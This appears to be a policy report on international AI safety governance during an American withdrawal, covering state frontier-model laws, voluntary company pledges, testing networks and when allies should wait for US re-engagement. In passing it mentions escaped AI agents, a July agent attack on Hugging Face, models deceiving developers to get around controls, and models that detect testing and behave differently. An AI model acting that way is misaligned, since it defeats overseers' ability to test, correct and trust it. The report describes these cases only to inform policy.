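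The panel therefore has to work mostly with what developers, testing institutes and victims of accidents disclose. If the states and companies at President Macron's November meeting publish their test results as promised, the panel could compare results from different institutes, explain where they disagree, and give countries without their own testers an account they can use. When Britain's institute finds dangerous abilities in a model, for example, a South African minister may want to hear about them from a non-British source.

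A UN assessment can also help a government justify its own rules. A law that cites a panel of 40 experts looks less like an attack on American companies than one that cites a European regulator. It is too early to know whether governments will use the panel's work this way.

### Universal bodies and small coalitions

Chatham House argues against relying on universal bodies because they cannot enforce anything against a powerful state and lack the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, a problem that spending cuts have made worse. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* also says that the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree. Chatham House adds that the need for consensus weakens these bodies' texts to what every member will accept. Even national institutes have far less money than the AI companies. Chatham House notes that the £100 million Britain first promised its institute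 over two years is less than a major developer spends in a week.

The UN's record supports some of these criticisms. Governments agreed on the AI panel in September 2024, and its first report came out 22 months later. The Council of Europe's convention has moved more slowly, even though far fewer countries are involved. The complaint about consensus closely fits the weapons talks but not the panel, because the General Assembly voted on it. Small groups are also weak on enforcement. The nine states that signed the November declaration in Paris cannot send inspectors to the United States either.

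Camelli and de Mooij reply that small groups are quicker because they leave most of the world out. They count 118 countries that belong to no international initiative on AI governance. More than 150 have no major computing hub for AI, and American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. In their view, only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people who live with the results. Their conclusion is not surprising, since Norway paid for the paper and their research centre exists to promote international cooperation. The figure of 118 may now overstate the problem, because 90 states signed the New Delhi declaration a month after the paper came out, though signing a declaration drafted by others includes a state only in a limited way.

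The effect of exclusion on safety, as opposed to fairness, depends on the task. It is small for testing before release, since fixes usually reach users everywhere. It is larger for incidents, because an escaped AI agent can enter a network in any country, and a government with no contact point can neither send nor receive warnings.

So small coalitions should probably do the testing, and the General Assembly should take on the few jobs that need every country. The best candidate is incident reporting, which Bengio described to the Security Council. The Assembly could adopt a common definition of a serious AI incident and ask every member to name an office that sends and receives reports. A majority could do this at the next session even if the United States voted no. The United States might ignore the request, and its developers would still decide how much to disclose about their internal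 accidents. But a hospital in Lusaka or a ministry in Canberra could report an incident in terms that everyone else understood.

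## American states and companies as partners in place of Washington

California can require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to disclose AI accidents because all three have their headquarters there. The UN General Assembly can ask governments to report accidents, but it can't compel these companies to disclose them. Foreign governments that no longer expect help from Washington might therefore look for it elsewhere in the United States.

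American states and AI companies are the main candidates to replace the federal government as partners in international AI arrangements. Such a partner must be able to provide something an arrangement needs, such as a legal duty on developers, early access to a model or a report of an accident. States can pass laws and fine companies that break them, but the Constitution limits the agreements they can make with foreign governments. Companies can make promises to any government, but they can later withdraw them.

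### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier models, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in President Biden's reporting order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that by May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above that threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI. The real number is almost certainly higher, because developers rarely publish their figures. Anthropic, which has no model among those three, also publishes documents to comply with the law.

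A developer of that size has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- send that office a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks it has assessed from using its models internally
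- refrain from punishing employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The summaries on internal use partly fill a gap in European law, which mostly covers models that companies sell.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers of the same size as California's SB 53 does and requires similar documents, but it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and does not protect whistleblowers. In 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law, and its version also requires outside audits.

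| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
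| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Required | Required, with exceptions |

The deadlines are close enough that a company could probably use one procedure for all of them, but the definitions differ more. In California, a developer has to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, whereas the European code covers theft even when nobody is hurt. California also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not when this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to tell California about the July attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

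Foreign governments also have no right to see the reports. California may pass them to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention other countries. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. A short amendment could add foreign testing institutes to the list of permitted recipients, which would probably be the most useful thing California could do for those institutes.

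The published frameworks vary in quality. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with a bare-bones document that describes its practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 writes into law practices that big companies already claimed to follow. This helped the bill pass, but it also means the law changes less than its supporters sometimes suggest.

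### What a state may agree with a foreign government

The Constitution forbids American states to make treaties. Under its Compact Clause, they also need the consent of Congress for any agreement with another state or a foreign power. Since 1893, the Supreme Court has applied the clause only to agreements that increase the power of states at the federal government's expense, although read literally it would also cover much routine business. In later cases, judges have looked at whether an agreement creates a joint regulator, depends on the other side taking the same action, or stops a state from changing its own law.

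American states sign modest documents with foreign governments quite often. Between 2022 and 2024, Britain signed non-binding trade memoranda with at least eight states, including Indiana and Texas. A memorandum between California and the British AI Security Institute to compare testing methods would not be unusual.

A state law can still fail if it interferes with federal foreign policy, even without an agreement. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because Congress had set its own sanctions. Three years later the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because presidents had negotiated a different approach with European governments. But in 2008 the Court held that a president could not override state law with a memorandum alone. Trump's speeches against global AI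 governance are therefore probably not enough to override a state's reporting rules.

Citing Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, the law professor Kevin Frazier argued more broadly to a House committee in September 2025 that AI's threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a federal matter. His view of who should regulate them is reasonable, but Congress had not regulated them, and under American law states can usually act until it does.

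### California's carbon market with Quebec

California and Quebec have already tested these limits by linking their carbon markets. Each government caps the greenhouse gases that large companies may emit by issuing a limited number of allowances, and a company has to hand one over for every tonne it emits. Since 2014 the two governments have accepted each other's allowances and sold them at joint auctions, so a refinery near Los Angeles can meet its obligations with allowances from Quebec. Each government wrote its own regulations, and the two then signed an agreement to keep those regulations compatible.

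The first Trump administration sued California in October 2019 over the link between its carbon market and Quebec's, calling it an illegal treaty, an unauthorised compact and an intrusion into foreign affairs. In March 2020 a federal judge, William Shubb, rejected the treaty and compact claims because the agreement had created no regulator with powers of its own and either government could change its rules or leave. In July he rejected the foreign affairs claim because the administration had not identified a clear federal policy that the link contradicted. The Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021, so no higher court has ruled on the link.

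The same freedom to leave weakened the market. Ontario joined in January 2018, but a new premier withdrew the province within months, and companies could no longer trade the allowances they held.

A similar arrangement for AI could start with incident reports. If Canada passed a law that defined a serious incident as California's does, the two governments could accept the same form from developers, and their officials could exchange whatever was not confidential. The arrangement would create no joint agency, and either side could withdraw. Under Judge Shubb's reasoning, the Compact Clause would not prohibit it.

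The foreign affairs argument would be harder to defeat than it was in 2020, because AI bears more directly on national security than carbon allowances do and Trump has stated his opposition to global governance much more clearly. California should therefore avoid writing foreign countries into its duties on developers. A law ordering OpenAI to admit British testers would invite a lawsuit. It would be much easier to defend a law that required an evaluation by any qualified outside body and let OpenAI choose the British institute.

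### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress can remove all these options by passing a law that overrides, or preempts, state rules. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible cuts in federal funding for states whose laws his administration considers onerous. The order could not override SB 53, because only Congress or a court can do that.

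In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, the act would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, federal law would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

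Bullock, who works on AI law and safety, calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed but opposes it as written. He thinks courts would read its preemption clause broadly, blocking more than the three state laws the draft copies. But he also explains why the states' laws are a poor substitute for a federal one. Illinois, for instance, requires auditors to follow best practice but gives no agency explicit power to define it. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, they will tend to hire whoever causes them the least trouble. The draft would give the federal testing institute $100 million a year and broad authority to set conditions for auditors.

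In September, senators were negotiating another bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither bill had become law by early December.

Preemption could benefit allied governments if Washington shared what it learned. A well-funded federal institute with legal powers would know far more about frontier models than any California state office, and the House draft directs federal agencies to form alliances with friendly governments on research and technical standards. But for other governments, the main advantage of state laws is that the White House doesn't administer them. Under preemption, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and the export controls of its secretary, Howard Lutnick, cut ENISA off from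 Mythos.

### The coalition that stayed in the Paris climate agreement

On 1 June 2017, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The governors of California, New York and Washington State formed the US Climate Alliance the same day, and about two dozen governors eventually joined. Within a week, more than 1,200 governors, mayors, companies, investors and universities had signed the "We Are Still In" declaration. Former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg and California governor Jerry Brown then started America's Pledge, a project to measure what these promises added up to.

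In 2018 the project estimated that existing policies, promises and market trends would bring American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2025. The national target under the Paris agreement was a cut of 26% to 28%, so the country was on course to achieve a little under two-thirds of it. Some of that reduction would have happened without the coalition, because cheap gas and renewable power were already replacing coal.

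The coalition also did some of the federal government's work abroad. Its members ran their own pavilion at the 2017 UN climate conference in Bonn, and in 2018 Bloomberg gave the UN's climate office $4.5 million to help fill a gap in American funding. Members could not vote in the negotiations or submit a national target, but Trump could not stop them from setting their own rules on electricity and buildings. Texas, which emits more than any other state, never joined.

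Working with states and companies is easier on AI than on climate in some ways and harder in others. No single state could deliver the climate target, but California's legislature can put duties on most of the leading frontier developers because they have their headquarters there. However, Californian officials cannot inspect the many of the largest data centres that are in other states, including Tennessee and Texas. A state or company can also cut emissions by itself, and each tonne helps, whereas a summary of dangerous behaviour inside OpenAI helps Norway only if somebody is allowed to send it to the Norwegian government.

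The climate companies also often had a commercial reason to keep their promises, because solar power was getting cheaper. But a frontier AI developer that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### The promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Four more joined later. Each company was to choose its own threshold for when a severe risk from its models became intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below that threshold. If it could not, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

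METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. They included most of the large American developers. Voluntary pledges often achieve less, though publishing a framework was the easiest part of the pledge to fulfil.

CSIS cites a tracker by Project Midas that grades companies on how well they have kept the Seoul commitments. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. CSIS also cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both groups want stricter rules, so their grades are probably harsher than an industry body's would be. The second finding depends less on judgment, though, because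 it concerns whether a company reported such tests at all.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. The company had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published no safety information about it until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians could do little more than write a letter, because the Seoul text named no one to settle such disputes.

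Agreements to give testers access have a better record. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both the American and British institutes, and Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's institute in October 2025. These agreements work partly because developers learn from the tests, whereas a framework that specifies when a developer should stop offers no such benefit.

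### What Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to help control their products. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already proposed an international body in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he wanted it to govern the AI labs and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. He based the idea on aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

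Altman argued at the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that a company should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, adds that he wanted common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also asked for fast incident reports and for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and similar systems could warn each other.

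Xinhua reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted verification, common tests, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, made the more specific suggestion that companies be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Investigators could use them to work out how an attack happened without relying on the developer's account. Altman and Amodei do not appear to have offered this, and it would be a bigger concession for their companies, since the traces could reveal how their agents work.

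Altman said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, and Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. Neither told the Council what finding would make him stop. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since the two CEOs first called for pacing development. The releases don't prove bad faith, because a company can test a model properly and still release it.

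OpenAI also does not want to replace Washington. It asked the United States to lead the work on global standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, reports that the company wants testing institutes around the world to help set those standards through the American institute. OpenAI gives a practical reason in its proposal for a federal law, which lists things that no company can supply, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons, and secure computers for testing. Britain can supply some of these, but few other countries could.

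### Promises under pressure

Anthropic's safety policy shows how quickly a voluntary commitment can change. Anthropic published the policy, which it describes as the first of its kind, in September 2023. The original version committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

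The argument has some force, and governments make much the same one when they refuse to act without their rivals. But Anthropic, the company with the best grade for keeping its Seoul commitments, gave up a promise close to the centre of them. Amodei's assurance to the Security Council seven months later was vaguer than the policy Anthropic had abandoned.

Companies also have to consider what the White House can do to them. In the month Anthropic changed its policy, it also fell out with the Pentagon over its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ma (2026) reported that Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, but Anthropic kept its limits. In September, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI apparently complied when the White House asked them to withhold new models from British testers.

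Two cases suggest that a developer may defy Washington over a principle it regards as its own, but probably not for a foreign institute. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the American government for export permission, and a dispute with it over testers in London would gain them few customers. Foreign governments should therefore expect the access that companies give them usually to continue, but to fail at some of the times they need it most.

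State law withstands federal pressure better than voluntary arrangements do. A developer can drop a voluntary arrangement when the White House asks, but it must still send California an incident report. To end that duty, the administration has to win in court or get a bill through Congress, and both take time. California's carbon market, for example, kept running throughout the federal lawsuit.

### Should the regulated help to regulate?

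The main reason to work with companies is their knowledge, since a developer's engineers usually understand its models best. Companies can also adopt common practices sooner than diplomats can negotiate them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes work with the Appia Foundation to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries. If most frontier developers report incidents in the same format, governments can more easily require that format later.

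The main objection is that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, and CSIS provides some evidence for this. Drafts of New York's bill and California's SB 53 both required companies to use outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement from both after industry opposition. The requirement survived in Illinois, so companies do not always win. Still, the laws that pass tend to resemble what the industry already does.

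Companies' support for regulation can also be selective. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it wanted mandatory national safety rules and would support state laws until Congress acted. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI backed four California bills, two of which Newsom had just signed, and asked for mandatory tests of a model's alignment before deployment. These are real concessions, but OpenAI also wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also notes that the evaluator could not block a release under the framework OpenAI published in June.

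Smaller developers also worry that large companies will welcome rules their rivals can't afford to follow, a concern Vance raised in Paris. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in established companies and should suit both open and closed models. Start-ups would have more reason to expect such standards if someone other than the established companies wrote the final text.

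Aviation, one of Altman's own models, shows why regulators rely on companies and how that can go wrong. American regulators lack the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so they let manufacturers' employees do much of the work. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, and investigators criticised the arrangement after two crashes killed 346 people. The regulator needed Boeing's knowledge, but it also needed enough experts of its own to question it.

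Governments could invite AI developers to submit evidence and comment on drafts, but leave them out of the decision on what counts as a pass. The November declaration in Paris made this separation less clear because companies signed it alongside states. That did little harm, since the text was voluntary and the companies were making promises of their own. It would be a mistake to give companies the same role as states in a body that judged whether they had kept those promises. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband made a similar point at the Security Council when he said the companies were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

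Foreign governments could also work with states and companies together. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its current safety framework, though the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the shutdown promise they made in Paris into their frameworks, the state's attorney general could enforce it. France or Norway could ask them to do so without an agreement with California, and the companies would have to explain publicly if they later removed the promise.

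## Keeping institutions ready for an American return

A safety promise that California can enforce will still apply when a new president takes office in January 2029. International institutions must also last until then if the next administration is to rejoin them.

An institution is in a holding pattern when its members keep it running but deliberately limit its work so that an absent state can later rejoin. If members instead add tasks and rules, they are making progress without the absent state, which may later have to accept terms it did not help write. In a slow decline, meetings and results dwindle without anyone deciding that they should. A decline can look just like a holding pattern for a year or two. The best way to tell them apart is to ask whether members still produce work that they use, and whether they know what they would restore if the absent state came back.

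*Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) reports that several American programmes were in decline by January 2026. One was AI Connect, which the State Department ran with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It had held no events since November 2024, and its status was unclear. At the launch of the network of AI safety institutes, the United States had promised $3.8 million for research through its foreign aid agency. The administration later shut that agency down, so much of the money probably never arrived.

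### Ways to keep a place open

Members can avoid using words in an institution's title that the US government campaigns against. They can limit the agenda to technical work, since officials who disagree about regulation may still agree on how to score a test. A low budget helps because nobody then depends on American dues. In a treaty, members can suspend clauses instead of deleting them, as the Pacific trade group did. They can also keep the United States on the membership list and invite its officials to meetings.

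Countries sometimes use the seats left open for them. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, but Tanner and colleagues report that it took part at working level in the UN's Global Dialogue that July.

All of these have drawbacks. An institution with a vague name and hardly any money is easy to rejoin but also easy to ignore, and its members may stop sending their best people.

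### Three names for the American institute

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the clearest example in AI of an institution kept ready for an American return. The American institute chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, so the other members had to decide what to do when that institute changed.

The US AI Safety Institute did not take part in the Paris summit of February 2025. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of a press release under which the institute would keep most of its responsibilities, including its work with other countries. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the new name would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which leaves out the word "safety".

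The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the institute's new duties. Staff would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They would also assess the AI systems of American adversaries, look for hidden back doors in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This put the institute in an odd position in the network, because another member, the EU's AI Office, regulates American developers.

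By October 2026 the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had signed an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA rushed to comply. NIST's CAISSI page lists duties in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

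The institute's leadership has also changed often. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the director's job after four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained about the turnover. He also asked why the institute had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why it had reportedly been blocked from publishing its assessments of models.

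In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior agency officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the agency's findings, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others think that being closer to the president could increase its small budget.

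ABC News also reported in early November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, the institute asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Testers measure it to learn, for example, whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. So the institute is still doing work that foreign testers can use, though guidance on methods is less sensitive than a finding about a particular company's model.

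### What the network dropped and what it kept

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, describe it as part of a wider trend, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

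The members most likely did this to keep the United States involved, though they have not said so publicly. They also narrowed the network's aims. In 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes aimed to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions. The 2025 announcement was about measuring what models can do and building public trust so that more people adopt them. The network's work on measuring risks is still useful, but governments that want advice on how to respond to those risks now have to look elsewhere.

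Joint testing continued, mostly without Americans. The United States helped run the first joint test in 2024 but is not named as a participant in the next two. In the second, dated February 2025, testers checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

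The third test covered AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the network published the results that July, when it met in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls the test the network's largest so far.

Singapore led the part of the testing on fraud and leaks of private information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In their best languages, the two agents passed about 57% and 35% of the safety checks. Even for the best combinations of model and risk, the pass rate was only 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier test of ordinary conversations. The two tests differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that models are less safe as agents than in conversation. The testers also had AI models grade the agents'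 behaviour, but these graders disagreed with human reviewers about a quarter of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

Britain led the part on hacking. Agents ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A careless tester could therefore conclude that a model is harmless when it failed because the test was broken.

The members finished their first joint guidance for outside evaluators at their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers how to choose a test, get a model's best performance and keep results comparable. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds on American guidance from NIST, and the members plan to work on agents next. The United States was still listed as a member.

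American and British testers also worked together directly that month to examine Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, as Khanna notes in his letter. Shared interest in a Chinese model probably helped this cooperation more than the network's new name did. Two months later, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers.

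The network's aims remain on hold, but it has made progress on methods. The concession on its name has had few visible benefits. American officials kept their seat, which they might otherwise have given up, but they did not take part in the large 2025 test or protect the British institute's access in 2026. By then, the administration no longer preferred even the term "AI".

### The International AI Safety Report and company reporting

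The governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first edition, published in January 2025, named the US Commerce Department. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition, published in February 2026, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the United States objected to the content or to international projects in general.

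Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 29 countries, including China, that nominated advisers to their report, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The British institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the staff. Many of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts. The report therefore lost little expertise when it lost the official endorsement of the United States.

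The report was narrowed to risks at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, but its ambitions were not lowered to win back US endorsement. It makes no policy recommendations, which should make it easier for a later administration to sign. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Methods that the network's institutes agree on now may therefore be out of date by 2029.

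Company reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process depends even less on the American government. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme that publishes AI developers' answers to a common questionnaire about how they find and manage risks. Twenty organisations had reported by that September, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scheme is voluntary and the OECD does not check the answers, so it is less rigorous than an inspection but easy to keep running. Scott and Pan (2026) observe in *Allies and partners* that many countries are still working with the OECD on AI although the United States has pulled back.

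### Precedents for returning and for waiting

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice and returned once. Under the agreement's rules, the first withdrawal, which President Trump announced in June 2017, could not take effect until 4 November 2020, but rejoining took only 30 days. President Biden applied on his first day in office, and the United States was back after 107 days outside. He did not need Senate approval, because the negotiators had kept the emissions targets non-binding, partly to avoid a Senate vote.

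The second US withdrawal from the Paris agreement took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the United States out of the 1992 climate convention, and only parties to the convention can join the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote, so the next return may take longer.

The absences were much longer at UNESCO. The United States left at the end of 1984 and came back in 2003, then left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. UNESCO adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, while the United States was outside, but this did not deter it from returning. In 2023 John Bass, a senior State Department official, argued for returning partly because UNESCO was shaping technology standards while China was a member and the United States was not. The United States will leave for a third time at the end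 of December 2026.

The World Trade Organization shows how long an institution can wait for the United States to cooperate again. Its Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes and needs three judges for each case. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. A country that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by appealing. Biden changed much of Trump's foreign policy, but he did not lift the block.

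In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and others set up an interim arrangement under an existing WTO rule on arbitration. Members promise to take appeals against each other to arbitrators from an agreed pool. Any WTO member can join, and the arrangement is to last only until the Appellate Body works again. By mid-2025 arbitrators had decided just two appeals, though some governments may have settled because they knew an appeal was possible. The arrangement does nothing about disputes with the United States, but it lets members hear appeals among themselves while leaving the Appellate Body in place for an American return.

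In all of these cases, the other members could keep working without ruling out an American return. A new president mattered more to that return than anything they did, but was not enough to restore American support for the WTO.

### Waiting or proceeding: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a year of AI safety coordination with the United States is worth 100 points, a year of progress without it 30 points, and a year of waiting for it to return 10 points. If other countries wait, the United States has a 25% chance of returning each January. If they proceed, they create some rules that Washington dislikes, and the chance falls to 15%.

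The speed of AI progress determines *d*, the share of its value that coordination keeps if it is delayed by a year. If progress is slow, *d* might be 0.9, but if it is fast, *d* might be 0.5 because dangerous models would arrive before the coordination does.

Let *V* be the expected value of a policy, and *x* the points it earns in a year without the United States. The policy earns *x* this year. If the United States returns next January, coordination is worth 100 points in that year, 100*d* in the following one and so on, which adds up to 100/(1 − *d*). If not, the members face the same situation again. So

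*V* = *x* + *d* [ *p* × 100/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) *V* ]

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = [ *x* + 100*dp*/(1 − *d*) ] / [ 1 − *d*(1 − *p*) ].

| Assumptions | Waiting | Proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 723 | 702 |
| Slow, but no return is possible before January 2029 | 661 | 662 |
| Slow, and proceeding does not put Washington off (*p* is 25% either way) | 723 | 785 |
| Fast AI progress | 56 | 78 |
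| Fast, and proceeding rules out any return | 56 | 60 |

Waiting is better only in the first row, and only slightly. With slow progress, waiting is better only if proceeding would cut the yearly chance of an American return from 25% to below about 17%. With fast progress, the other countries should proceed even if the United States would then never return.

Larger differences would again favour waiting. If proceeding without the United States were worth only 15 points a year, waiting would be better in both of the first two rows. A value that low may be realistic for limits on frontier training, where the others can do little alone. For shared test methods, even 30 points may be too low.

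The example may make waiting look better than it is, because it assumes the United States stays after it returns. The United States rejoined both the Paris agreement and UNESCO and then decided to leave again, so other governments would be unwise to count on it staying.

### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The most immediate change will be in oversight. Khanna wrote his letter as the senior Democrat on a committee with a Republican majority, so Lutnick could ignore it. Committees under Democratic control can summon officials and subpoena documents, including any assessments the institute has not published.

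Congress also controls spending. Trump can veto a budget, but presidents often accept items they dislike to keep the government open. The $100 million a year for the testing institute in the House draft of the Great American AI Act would be a tiny part of the federal budget. Congress could also write the institute's duties into law, including joint tests with foreign institutes, so that a commerce secretary could not change them alone.

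These steps would prepare for an American return but would not cause one. Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Congress cannot make a president sign a declaration or negotiate in good faith, and it has little control over what American diplomats say at the G7. Democrats also do not necessarily want what foreign governments want. Most of Khanna's letter is about Chinese models, and he was particularly worried that the institute had stopped reporting on their propaganda.

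Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. He could change his mind on some points before then, as his administration did in October when it let developers give British testers early access again. But a full return probably depends on the next president, who may well be another Republican with similar views.

A president who wanted to return could rejoin the work of the institutes' network in a day, since it has no treaty. A binding treaty on frontier models would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so any such treaty would need votes from both parties. Congress can instead approve some agreements by simple majorities in both houses, as it usually does for trade deals. Other governments that want a quick American return therefore have a reason to avoid treaties, although a later president could also withdraw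 without Congress from any arrangement joined that way.

### Patience and the risk of a veto

The case for patience is that the United States could add a lot, since no coalition of other countries can inspect American developers. Contacts between testers take years to build but little effort to maintain. Scott and Pan, who write mainly for American policymakers, call the network an "excellent starting point" for sharing information about AI risks, and want the United States and Britain to share their test results with other countries. If the network had broken up in 2025, anyone in Washington who agreed with them would have to rebuild it.

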